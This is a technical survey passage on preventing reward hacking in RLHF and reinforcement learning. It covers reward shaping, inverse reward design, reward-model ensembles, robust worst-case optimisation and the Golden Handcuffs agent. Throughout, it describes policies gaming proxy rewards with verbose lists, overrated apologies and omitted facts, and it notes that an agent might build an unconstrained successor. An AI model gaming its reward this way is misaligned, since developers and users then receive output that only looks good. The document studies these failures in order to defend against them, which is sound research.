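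In one small environment, an agent carried bottles along a corridor and could drop and break them. It averaged 6.5 during training with a new method and 1.8 with an earlier method that used a fixed threshold. In another environment, where the agent had to push a box without trapping it in a corner, the new method scored −10 and the earlier one scored 11. Changing the units of either objective could also reverse the outcome. After training, the best new method and the earlier one did about equally well.

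Those results came from bending the agent's estimates of its total future reward. When Smith and colleagues bent the reward at each step instead, as an intermediary would, the advantage in the bottle task disappeared. They attribute this to differences in learning speed. For agents that act over many steps, the two versions can also favour different behaviour. Ten separate gains of 1 are worth 10 · log 2, or 6.9, if the curve applies to each step, but only log 11, or 2.4, if it applies to the total. An agent can avoid the effect of a per-step curve by collecting many small rewards, but a language model that receives one score per response cannot.

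### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. They sample M responses to the prompt from the starting policy, score them, and use

r̃(x, y) = the average of σ(r(x, y) − r_ref,m(x)) over the M responses.

Preference as Reward uses as its reward the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new response to one from the starting policy. The table shows how much each reward rises per point for a small increase in score, when there is one reference response.

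| Lead over the reference score | Chance of beating the reference response | Gain per point, log-sigmoid | Gain per point, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Above the reference score, the two curves flatten in much the same way. Below it, the log-sigmoid has no lower limit and gives the policy a strong incentive to improve its worst responses, whereas the sigmoid flattens again and stays between 0 and 1.

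The sigmoid follows from two design principles: the reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and level off later. Some versions of the paper add a third, that the score should be measured against a reference response. Both of the first two principles concern the training algorithm as well as the reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward is still to come. The advantage, which is the difference between the actual and the predicted reward, sets the direction and size of each update. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards are hard for the critic to predict, and that the resulting errors make the advantages unstable and the updates too aggressive. In their runs, the critic's error was smaller and steadier with the bounded reward.

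They compared the method with seven alternatives on Gemma2-2B, a model with two billion parameters. The reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of held-out comparisons. Four of the alternatives rewrite the score:

- Mean-std rescaling subtracts the running mean of the scores and divides by their running standard deviation.
- Clipping limits scores to within one standard deviation of the running mean.
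- Min-max rescaling maps the lowest score so far to 0 and the highest to 1.
- The log-sigmoid transformation uses the 85th percentile as its reference.

The other three change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, ODIN separates a response's length from its quality, and the regularised model is trained with a penalty on large scores.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each trained policy's responses with the starting model's. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often the trained policy won, with and without a correction for length, and MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate at the point in training where each policy did best on a separate test set. The other columns give results from the end of training.

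| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Win rate (%) | Average length | MT-Bench | Length-controlled win rate at best point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 50.0 | 899 | 4.56 | 50.0 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2,008 | 1.93 | 70.5 |
| WARM | 60.7 | 63.2 | 1,073 | 4.73 | 70.0 |
| ODIN | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3,672 | 1.36 | 69.0 |
| Regularised reward model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1,868 | 1.45 | 69.4 |
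| Mean-std rescaling | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3,183 | 1.51 | 69.9 |
| Clipping | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3,096 | 1.26 | 70.6 |
| Min-max rescaling | 67.0 | 70.9 | 1,159 | 4.88 | 69.0 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 53.8 | 1,556 | 4.82 | 72.2 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8 | 75.4 | 1,207 | 5.06 | 69.4 |

Training on the raw score ruined the model's answers. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, the model wrote about "celestial gardens" and "holographic compass landmarks". In a similar run on other data, a user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compared with one to Las Vegas, and the model described the beaches at length without giving a price. Preference as Reward ended highest on every measure of quality, while the log-sigmoid policy fell just below the starting model on the benchmark's length-corrected score.

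The last column shows each policy at its best point, where all of them won about 70% of comparisons, including the one trained on the raw score. The log-sigmoid policy did best. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't raise peak performance, but it gives developers more time to stop training before performance collapses. In a second pass through the data, min-max rescaling and WARM also began to decline, while Preference as Reward held steady. That stability helps a developer who can't tell when the true reward has peaked, but one who can measure it reliably could train on the raw score, stop in time and do just as well.

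The table also doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' results. They compared policies at equal divergence and tuned the KL penalty for each reward, using weaker penalties for the transformed one. A comparison at a fixed point in training favours methods that learn too slowly to have overoptimised the reward by then.

Min-max rescaling came second even though it doesn't bend the score. Dividing every score by the same number has the same effect on the optimal policy as strengthening the KL penalty. Mean-std rescaling divides by the standard deviation instead of the range. The standard deviation is never more than half the range, so mean-std rescaling leaves the rewards at least twice as large as min-max rescaling does. Part of the benefit of all these methods may come from smaller rewards. Clipping is weak for a different reason, which is that its limits follow the running mean, so the cap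 rises as the policy's scores rise.

A further test suggests that the shape of the curve also matters. Fu and colleagues kept the raw score but raised the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. This reduced reward hacking and brought the proxy reward to about the same level as with Preference as Reward, but the win rate was still lower. Capping the raw score at 5 also reduced hacking, which fits the finding that performance broke down once the average score passed about 6.

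One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten. The sigmoid did much worse with no reference response, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding about the log-sigmoid.

### Results under other training algorithms

If the bounded reward helps mainly by steadying the critic, it should help less when there is no critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) provides a test. It samples several responses to the same prompt and, as *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) sets out, calculates each one's advantage from the rewards of the group:

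advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Adding a constant to every reward raises the group mean by the same amount, so GRPO's advantages don't change. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change them either, because it scales the numerator and denominator of each advantage equally. Mean-std and min-max rescaling therefore have no effect on these advantages. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so multiplying the rewards still changes the size of its updates.

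GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes much, but not all, of the flattening from a curved reward. Suppose four responses have leads of 6, 7, 8 and 9 points over the reference score. Their sigmoid rewards all lie between 0.9975 and 0.9999, which should leave the policy almost nothing to gain. After GRPO divides by their tiny standard deviation, the best response has an advantage of 0.91, compared with 1.34 under the raw score. Without the division, its advantage would be less than 0.001.

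Fu and colleagues ran further tests on four base models. With advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler algorithm that also uses a critic, training on the raw score again caused collapses. On Gemma2-2B, the win rate dropped to 40%, compared with about 74% with Preference as Reward. On Gemma2-9B, it dropped from about 50% to zero. Preference as Reward avoided that collapse but improved the model only modestly.

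Under GRPO, the differences were much smaller. Both rewards were stable on Gemma2-2B. On Llama 3.1-8B, the win rate fell from 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended at 62% with Preference as Reward. On Qwen3-4B, the raw score finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%.

This pattern suggests that part of the gain under PPO comes from steadier training, as Fu and colleagues' account of the critic implies. But GRPO's division also weakens the transformation, so the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. Running both rewards under Dr. GRPO would help separate them, because it has no critic and leaves the flattening intact. The critic isn't the whole cause of reward hacking, since the Llama model overoptimised its reward without one. On that model, direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model, reached 74% and beat training with either reward.

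### The order of responses stays the same

Bending the reward with a function that always increases keeps the responses to a prompt in their original order, so the apology still scores above the explanation. Best-of-n depends only on this order, so with a single reward model it selects the same response whether or not the reward is bent. Wang and colleagues' gains under best-of-n came from adding two rewards, where bending each score before adding them can change which response has the higher total.

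A transformation can still help in training because it changes how policies rank. Compare a policy that always gives the explanation with one that gives the hint half the time and the apology the other half. The explanation policy has an average raw score of 1 and the mixture has 1.5, so the mixture ranks higher. With log-sigmoid rewards, the averages are −0.69 for the explanation policy and −0.72 for the mixture, so the explanation policy ranks higher, as it should. Because the transformation flattens the top of the scale, a few very high scores compensate less for many poor ones.

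Under a weak KL penalty, the protection this gives depends on where the errors lie. If two responses are 6 and 8 points above the reference score, training on the raw score at β = 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher one by e²⁰⁰. With either curve, the factor is about 1.24. But if the correct answer is at the reference score and an overrated one is two points above it, both curves are still steep between them and give little protection. The apology was such a case, and it came to dominate the policy at β = 0.05. Because both curves have an upper limit, they do rule out the catastrophic outcome of heavy-tailed errors.

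Bending the reward also fails to remove biases that affect ordinary scores. *One Bias After Another* tested five strong reward models and found persistent biases linked to length, sycophancy, overconfidence, the order of answers and the style of particular models. If a reward model prefers the longer of two equally good answers, every increasing curve preserves that preference. The paper's remedy is applied after the reward model has been trained, and is meant for the simpler biases, which arise from spurious correlations. Each bias has to be identified before the remedy can target it, whereas a curve can be applied using only the score.

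Flattening the reward scale is a drawback when a high score is deserved. *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment* studies the opposite adjustment, amplifying the reward for preferred outputs. The KL penalty can make a trained model keep biases of the reference policy that conflict with what users want. Amplification counteracts this but raises the risk of reward hacking.

The trade-off is large for the brilliant proof that the reference policy would write once in a billion attempts. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy would write the proof almost every time if its raw score were two points above that of every other response. Under the log-sigmoid transformation with an 85th-percentile reference and the same β, no score could raise the proof's frequency above about 0.7%. The same ceiling applies to equally rare gibberish that the reward model overrates.

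## Treating the reward as uncertain and guarding against the worst case

An intermediary that also has an estimate of each score's reliability can lower the doubtful scores. This can change the order of the responses, which a curve can't do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed a version of this idea for hand-written rewards, and later researchers applied it to reward models.

### A written reward as evidence

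Suppose Alice, an engineer, builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass. She never thought of lava, so her reward doesn't mention it, and a robot that takes the reward literally has no reason to go around lava.

Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. She presumably chose it because it led to good behaviour on the maps she had in mind, so it is informative about dirt and grass but not about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation, where people take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

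The method describes each path by its features φ, such as the number of grass cells, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum w·φ. Let w* be the weights that Alice really wants and w̃ the weights she wrote. Let φ̃ be the average features of the robot's paths on the training map when it plans with w̃. The observation model is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(b · w*·φ̃).

Alice is therefore more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in training is good by her true standard. The number b sets how skilled a designer she is. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior,

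P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(b · w*·φ̃) / Z(w*),

where Z(w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward that Alice could have written. Without Z, the inference would favour weights that rate every path highly.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over four cells of grass and one over six cells of dirt. The robot loses one point per cell for the time it takes. If Alice minds grass, it loses another point per grass cell, so the grass route is worth −8 and the dirt route −6. If she doesn't mind, they are worth −4 and −6. Alice can write a reward that sends the robot over the grass or one that sends it along the dirt, and she writes the dirt one. At b = 1, she would make that choice 88% of the time if she minded grass and 12% of the time if she didn't. A robot that started with even odds now puts the chance that she minds grass at 88%.

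Suppose the robot initially considers a cell of lava equally likely to be worth 10, −1 or −12. Neither training route crosses lava, so Alice's choice was equally probable under all three values, and each keeps its probability of one third. On the robot's new map, the direct path crosses four cells of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses nine cells of dirt.

| True value of a lava cell | Direct path | Detour |
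|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | −9 |
| −1 | −5 | −9 |
| −12 | −16 | −9 |
| Average | −5 | −9 |
| Worst case | −16 | −9 |

A robot that maximises the average reward takes the direct path. Maximising the average is the same as planning with the average weights, so it ignores the uncertainty in the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample weights from the posterior and choose the path with the best worst case across those samples, which here is the detour.

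The robot can look for the worst weights once for a whole path or separately for each cell. Only the cell-by-cell version is strictly an intermediary, because it rewrites each cell's reward as the lowest value that any sampled weights assign to that cell. This version is more cautious and was more reliable in tests. A single sample that penalises lava is enough to keep the robot out of it, whereas the whole-path version needs one sample that captures the worst case for every kind of terrain at once.

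Worst-case planning also depends on where the zero point of each possible reward is set. Adding a constant to all the values under one set of weights does not change which path scores highest under them, but it can change which weights give the lowest value. The researchers tried measuring rewards relative to the robot's starting position, to its average behaviour in training, and to the other available paths. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map.

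### What happened in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps that they called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the test maps was lava. They counted how often the robot entered lava under four conditions:

- The robot had a separate indicator for lava, which never came on in training.
- Two sensors agreed about the terrain in training, but in the test one of them read lava as the target and the other read it as grass.
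- The robot had no lava indicator, only 50 numbers per cell whose distribution depended on the terrain, and Alice fitted her reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains.
- The robot received the same 50 numbers, but Alice trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and targets and attached her reward to its output.

Inverse reward design with cautious planning avoided lava far better than literal planning when the indicators were available. In the two-sensor case, the robot went to the target that both sensors agreed on. The results were similar when Alice fitted her reward to the raw numbers. The classifier made the task much harder for every method, because it often labelled at least one lava cell as a target before the robot had evaluated any path.

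One objection is that the true reward may not be among the hypotheses. If the map described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants, so inference could not find her true reward. The model also treats her mistakes as independent, so it does not cover a designer with a consistent bias. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge both limits and leave richer models to later work.

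The posterior also takes a lot of computation, because computing Z exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every reward that Alice could have written. The researchers used two shortcuts. One replaces the full set of rewards with a random sample. The other infers Alice's goals as if she had demonstrated b good runs on the training map. Both still require planning inside the inference, which is the bottleneck in larger environments.

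Caution can also lose reward. If the unfamiliar terrain had been gold worth 10 points, the robot would have taken the same detour and given up 15 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer, whose new judgements would replace some of the caution.

### Several reward models in place of one

With a learned reward, developers can get a rough measure of uncertainty by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and checking where they disagree. If r₁ to r_k are their scores for a response, two cautious ways to combine them are

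r̃ = min(r₁, …, r_k), and

r̃ = mean − λ · variance,

where λ sets the price of disagreement. Some researchers subtract the standard deviation instead of the variance. Suppose five reward models score two of the replies about the crashing program as follows.

| | Explanation | Apology |
|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | −0.5, 0.1, 1.8, 2.6, 3.0 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.80 |
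| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | −0.50 |

The apology scores higher on the mean and the median, and the explanation scores higher under all three cautious rules. With the variance penalty, the explanation scores higher once λ exceeds 0.21. At a KL coefficient of 0.05, training on the mean would multiply the odds of the apology against the explanation by about 3,000, whereas training on the mean minus half the variance would divide them by about 45,000.

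The arbitrary constants in Bradley-Terry scores cause trouble here too. If one model's scores for this prompt were all 10 points lower, the minimum would always be that model's score, and the other four models would have no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by adding a small term to reward-model training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

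*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested the cautious rules in 2023 by repeating the gold-model experiment with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same comparisons from different random seeds. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

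With proxies of 44 million parameters and best-of-n on up to 12,500 samples, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to overoptimisation. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single proxy when the labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy. The plain mean did overoptimise with noisy labels. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated the rest without noticeably lowering the gold score, whereas a single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2 and ended with a much lower gold score.

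With noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble, measured by its variance, grew to about two and a half times its initial level when the policy trained on the mean, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. This suggests that a policy trained on the mean moves towards responses that only some of the models overrate. Ensembles of four or five models performed about equally well, and both did better than ensembles of three.

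### Errors that every member shares

Those five proxies shared a pretrained network and data. Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data to examine how much that matters. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest summarisation models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more often and tended to overrate the same summaries.

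Ensembles with varied pretraining therefore worked better. With best-of-n, the summaries they selected beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models. These ensembles used the mean of their members' scores. Other ways of combining scores made little difference, though the minimum was generally worse. In reinforcement learning, ensembles with varied pretraining were the least prone to reward hacking. But a language model that had not learned from the preference data detected more hacking than a large reward model that had, so an evaluator trained on the same data as the ensemble may miss some of its hacking.

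Even varied pretraining did not prevent five exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues identified by hand. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

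A small change to the table shows why caution fails in such cases. If the five models scored the apology 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, its variance would equal the explanation's, and it would win under every rule. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way. They recommend measuring directly how far a response lies from the preference data.

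Averaging the reward models' weights, as WARM does, takes less compute than running an ensemble because only one network scores each response. It doesn't remove a shared error either. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". Only the preferred answer contained the word in 41% of the comparisons built from the policy's outputs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. The reward model then learned to favour the word itself. Specialised reward models, including weight-averaged ones, could not fix this without making the responses worse.

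Other methods estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) does so with an already trained reward model, while *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains one to output a distribution of scores for each response. Both address the objection that ensembles take too much memory and computation. But neither method adds information about what people want, so the estimated uncertainty can still be low when a bias runs through all the comparisons.

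### How small an error would reverse an update

A method can also be cautious about the direction of each training step instead of the score. Dr. GRPO makes a response more likely if its advantage (its score minus the group's average) is positive, and less likely if it is negative. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) assume that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign, and ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip each sign.

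A reward model converts a response into a list of features h, and its last layer turns them into a score, w·h plus a constant. If h̄ is the group's average, the advantage is A = w·(h − h̄). Changing w by a vector of length ε can change the advantage by at most ε‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The method allows for an error of up to ε in the weights, in whichever direction is worst for the response, and multiplies the response's advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. For example, two responses might each have an advantage of 0.5. The features of one lie at distance 1 from the group average, so Δ is 0.5, and those of the other lie at distance 5, so Δ is 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the advantages become 0.3 and −0.5. Training now reinforces the typical response and discourages the unusual one, even though the reward model scored them equally.

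In one set of experiments, the researchers chose ε so that Δ was smaller than ε for 40% of the responses in each batch. The method reversed the direction of the updates for all these doubtful responses, rather than just ignoring them.

Ono and colleagues argue against applying one worst case to the whole reward model because, in their setting, this adds the same correction to the update for every response, whether or not that response's score is reliable. Their method uses a separate worst case for each response. They compared it with ordinary training and with an ensemble of three reward models with a variance penalty. The table shows how often a gold judge preferred the final policy's response to a reference response.

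| Task and policy | Starting policy (%) | Dr. GRPO (%) | Ensemble (%) | Sign-based weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

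The gains shrank as the models grew and as the amount of preference data increased. On the summaries from Qwen2.5 1.5B, a method that changes how the reward model is trained did best, at 78.3%. The ensemble was at some disadvantage because the researchers built it from smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, though they report that larger ones did not help it with Pythia 1B. They also chose every method's settings by the gold judge's win rate, which developers without a gold judge could not do.

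The sign-based weights added negligible computation, and a training step took about 7.5 seconds with or without them. Although Δ is based on perturbing only the last layer, it also predicted which signs would stay the same under changes to the whole reward model, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The method still needs a KL penalty. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with and without the sign-based weights.

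Ono and colleagues acknowledge that their method targets only errors of sign, although a large error in the size of one score can shift the group average and flip other signs. A shared bias is also a problem. If a reward model has firmly learned to favour apologies, no small change to its weights will reverse that preference, and responses that apologise keep most of their advantage.

### The worst reward that fits the evidence

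An ensemble covers only the rewards its members happened to learn. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy over the reference policy's behaviour. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards. Their method builds on *Correlated Proxies*, which used the same correlation to set a penalty.

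In the example of the crashing program, the correlation is 0.41. The true reward has a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.45 over the reference policy's replies. Only two rewards fit all three numbers.

| Reply | Proxy score | True reward | Other reward that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Explanation | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Apology | 3 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The right-hand column describes a user who really wants an apology. We cannot rule that user out from the numbers alone. Always apologising earns 0.2 in the worst case, and always explaining earns −0.2. A policy that apologises half the time and explains the other half earns 0.6 under both rewards, more than any other policy guarantees. Its true reward is therefore nearly twice the reference policy's 0.32, even though the agent doesn't know which reward is right.

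With more than three possible replies, infinitely many rewards fit, but Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the worst one. Let g be the proxy gain, measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let r be the correlation. The gain under the worst reward, measured in the same way, is

r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* charged the policy for the whole of χ². Subtracting g² means that the policy pays only for changes in behaviour that don't contribute to the proxy gain. For the half-and-half policy, χ² and g² are both 2.33, so the penalty disappears.

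If the true reward belongs to the set, the formula gives a lower bound on the true gain. The guarantee does not cover behaviour that the reference policy never shows, because the correlation does not limit how bad such behaviour could be. The guarantee also depends on choosing the correlation r correctly. If the developers in the example had assumed a correlation of 0.9, both rewards that fit would have ranked the apology first. The agent would then always have apologised and earned a true reward of 0.2, less than it would have earned without training.

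The true reward may lie outside the hypotheses, an objection that inverse reward design also faced. A lower r admits rewards that differ more from the proxy, but makes the agent more cautious. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for managing diabetes. They note that there is no principled way to choose r, and that when the real correlation is unknown, it is unclear which worst case is relevant.

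A set of rewards that is too broad can also make the policy cautious about rewards that nobody would hold. Liu and colleagues offer a narrower version that considers only weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The worst-case weights then show which feature the policy is most exposed to. This version lost much of its advantage when the test reward used features that the agent had not seen in training, so its benefit depends on the designer listing the right features.

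The new method had a higher worst-case return than the one in *Correlated Proxies* in every environment, as expected, since it optimises that measure. A more informative test was to evaluate the trained policies on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlations. In traffic control and a simulated pandemic, the new policies generally had higher average rewards and less variation. In the language-model task, an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy and had a lower worst-case return than the new method.

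Some of the improvement came from longer training of a second network, which both methods use to compare the agent's behaviour with the reference policy's. Training this network for longer made the older method more robust too.

### Expecting disaster from anything new

The robot in Lavaland could be cautious about lava because lava was among its features. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) extends the argument to events nobody has listed. Its agent considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives shorter programs more weight. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it believes a reward of −L is possible, where L is large.

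After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. Suppose L is 999. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.2% to a future in which every reward is −999, its expected reward per step is at most 0.998 − 1.998 = −1. When its expected reward is −1 or lower, the agent hands control to a mentor, which can be a person or a trusted AI policy, until the expected reward rises above −1.

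Ebtekar and Cohen point out that compressing the real rewards into the top of the range has the same effect. With L = 999, a reward of r would become 0.999 + 0.001r on a scale from 0 to 1. In that form, the handcuffs are an intermediary that rescales the reward. This rescaling wouldn't change how most agents behave, but it affects this one because it believes that rewards lower on the scale can still occur somewhere.

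The safety proof follows the logic of the lava example. For any event that has never happened, such as the agent disabling a particular alarm, one possible environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives a reward of −L forever once the event occurs. Past experience provides no evidence against this environment, and its weight depends on how short a program can recognise the event. If the shortest such program has K bits, an L of at least 2^(K + C), for some constant C, guarantees that the agent's own planning never causes the event before a mentor does.

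This also limits reward hacking. The agent will not use an exploit that a short program can recognise unless a mentor has used it first. This holds even if the reward scores the exploit too highly and nobody thought of it in advance.

When the agent is unsure, a mentor acts in its place, so the agent does not freeze. Mentors also take over at random times to explore, with a probability that falls from one in ten at step 1,000 to one in a hundred at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps, and that mentors are in control less and less of the time.

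However, greater caution may require many more safety handovers. The proven limit on their number grows in proportion to L, and each extra bit needed to describe an event doubles the L needed to protect against it. With L = 999, a discount of 1% per step and a prior probability of one in a thousand for the true environment, the limit is about 690,000 steps. Protecting against an event that takes 100 bits to describe would need an L of at least 10³⁰.

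The agent avoids new outcomes, whether good or bad. The guarantee that blocks new disasters also blocks any simply described achievement that is beyond every mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, provided that someone can verify that they are safe. Their safety matters because the guarantee allows the agent to repeat whatever a mentor has done.

No computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior covers every computable environment. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks, which also seem to favour simple explanations, could approximate it, but they report no experiments. Even an exact version might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

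## Learning a correction from judgements of the agent's behaviour

Cautious methods guard against errors that nobody has located. Developers can also train an agent on a flawed reward, ask people to judge the agent's behaviour, and correct the reward where it conflicts with their judgements. The idea of choosing a reward by the behaviour it produces is older than reward models.

### Choosing a reward by its results

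Designers usually train an agent on the same reward that they use to judge it. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, separate the two uses: an objective reward evaluates the agent's behaviour, while a different reward may guide it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give the choice of a guiding reward a general form. Write h(r) for everything an agent does in its lifetime when it learns from reward r, and F for the objective. The optimal reward is

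r* = the r that maximises E[F(h(r))],

with the average taken over the environments the agent may face. At the inner level of this formula, the agent learns to maximise r. At the outer level, the designer compares candidate rewards by how well the resulting behaviour scores on F. The candidates include the objective itself, so the optimal reward never does worse.

Singh and colleagues tested this on a simulated animal in a grid with two boxes. A closed box holds food, which escapes unless the animal eats it immediately after opening the box. F is the number of meals. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the animal's 20,000 steps. The researchers tried 54,000 rewards, and the best one led to more meals than any reward that depended only on eating. It gave 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten, −0.01 for being hungry beside a freshly opened box and −0.05 for being hungry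 otherwise. The smaller penalty was enough to make the animal practise opening empty boxes, so it was ready when the food arrived.

An agent can benefit from a reward that differs from the objective because the agent is limited. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) simulated a bird searching three corridors for a worm. The bird couldn't see the worm from a distance or remember where it had already looked. When its reward counted only worms eaten, it caught about 0.009 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 6 if it had moved at random. An extra reward for actions it had not taken recently raised the figure to 75. A bird that remembered where it had searched caught 115. In a version where the bird could see the worm, the extra reward stopped helping once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was far enough to reach the worm from anywhere. Sorg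 and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the objective.

Trying thousands of rewards is slow, because each one requires training an agent. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead adjusted the reward gradually while the agent acted. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, apply the two-level formula to designers' hints. They start with a trusted primary reward r_p and an auxiliary reward r_aux that may or may not help, and train the agent on

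r̃(s, a) = f(s, a) + u(s) · r_p(s, a) + v(s) · r_aux(s, a),

where s is the situation, a is the action, and f, u and v are learned. At the inner level, the agent trains on r̃ until its policy settles. At the outer level, the method estimates how a small change in f, u or v would alter that settled policy, then makes the changes that raise the total primary reward. It also favours rewards that work for a short-sighted agent, since these give quick feedback.

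In a pole-balancing task, Gupta and colleagues used hints that rewarded the actions of a bad policy. Adding these hints directly to the primary reward produced a score of 9, while the learned combination of the two scored 476. With good hints, direct addition scored slightly higher, 499 against 487. In a small grid, the agent received 100 for reaching the goal and 50 for each visit to the centre, so it could keep collecting reward by circling the centre forever. The method learned to penalise entering the centre.

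All of this depends on a primary reward that measures what the designer wants. If developers used a learned proxy as the primary reward, the outer level would search for the training reward that produced the highest proxy score. In the example of the crashing program, it would favour the apology. Repairing a proxy requires further information about what people want.

### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

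Adding to a reward can easily go wrong. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the progress reward again and again.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the additions that avoid this. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, add

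γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

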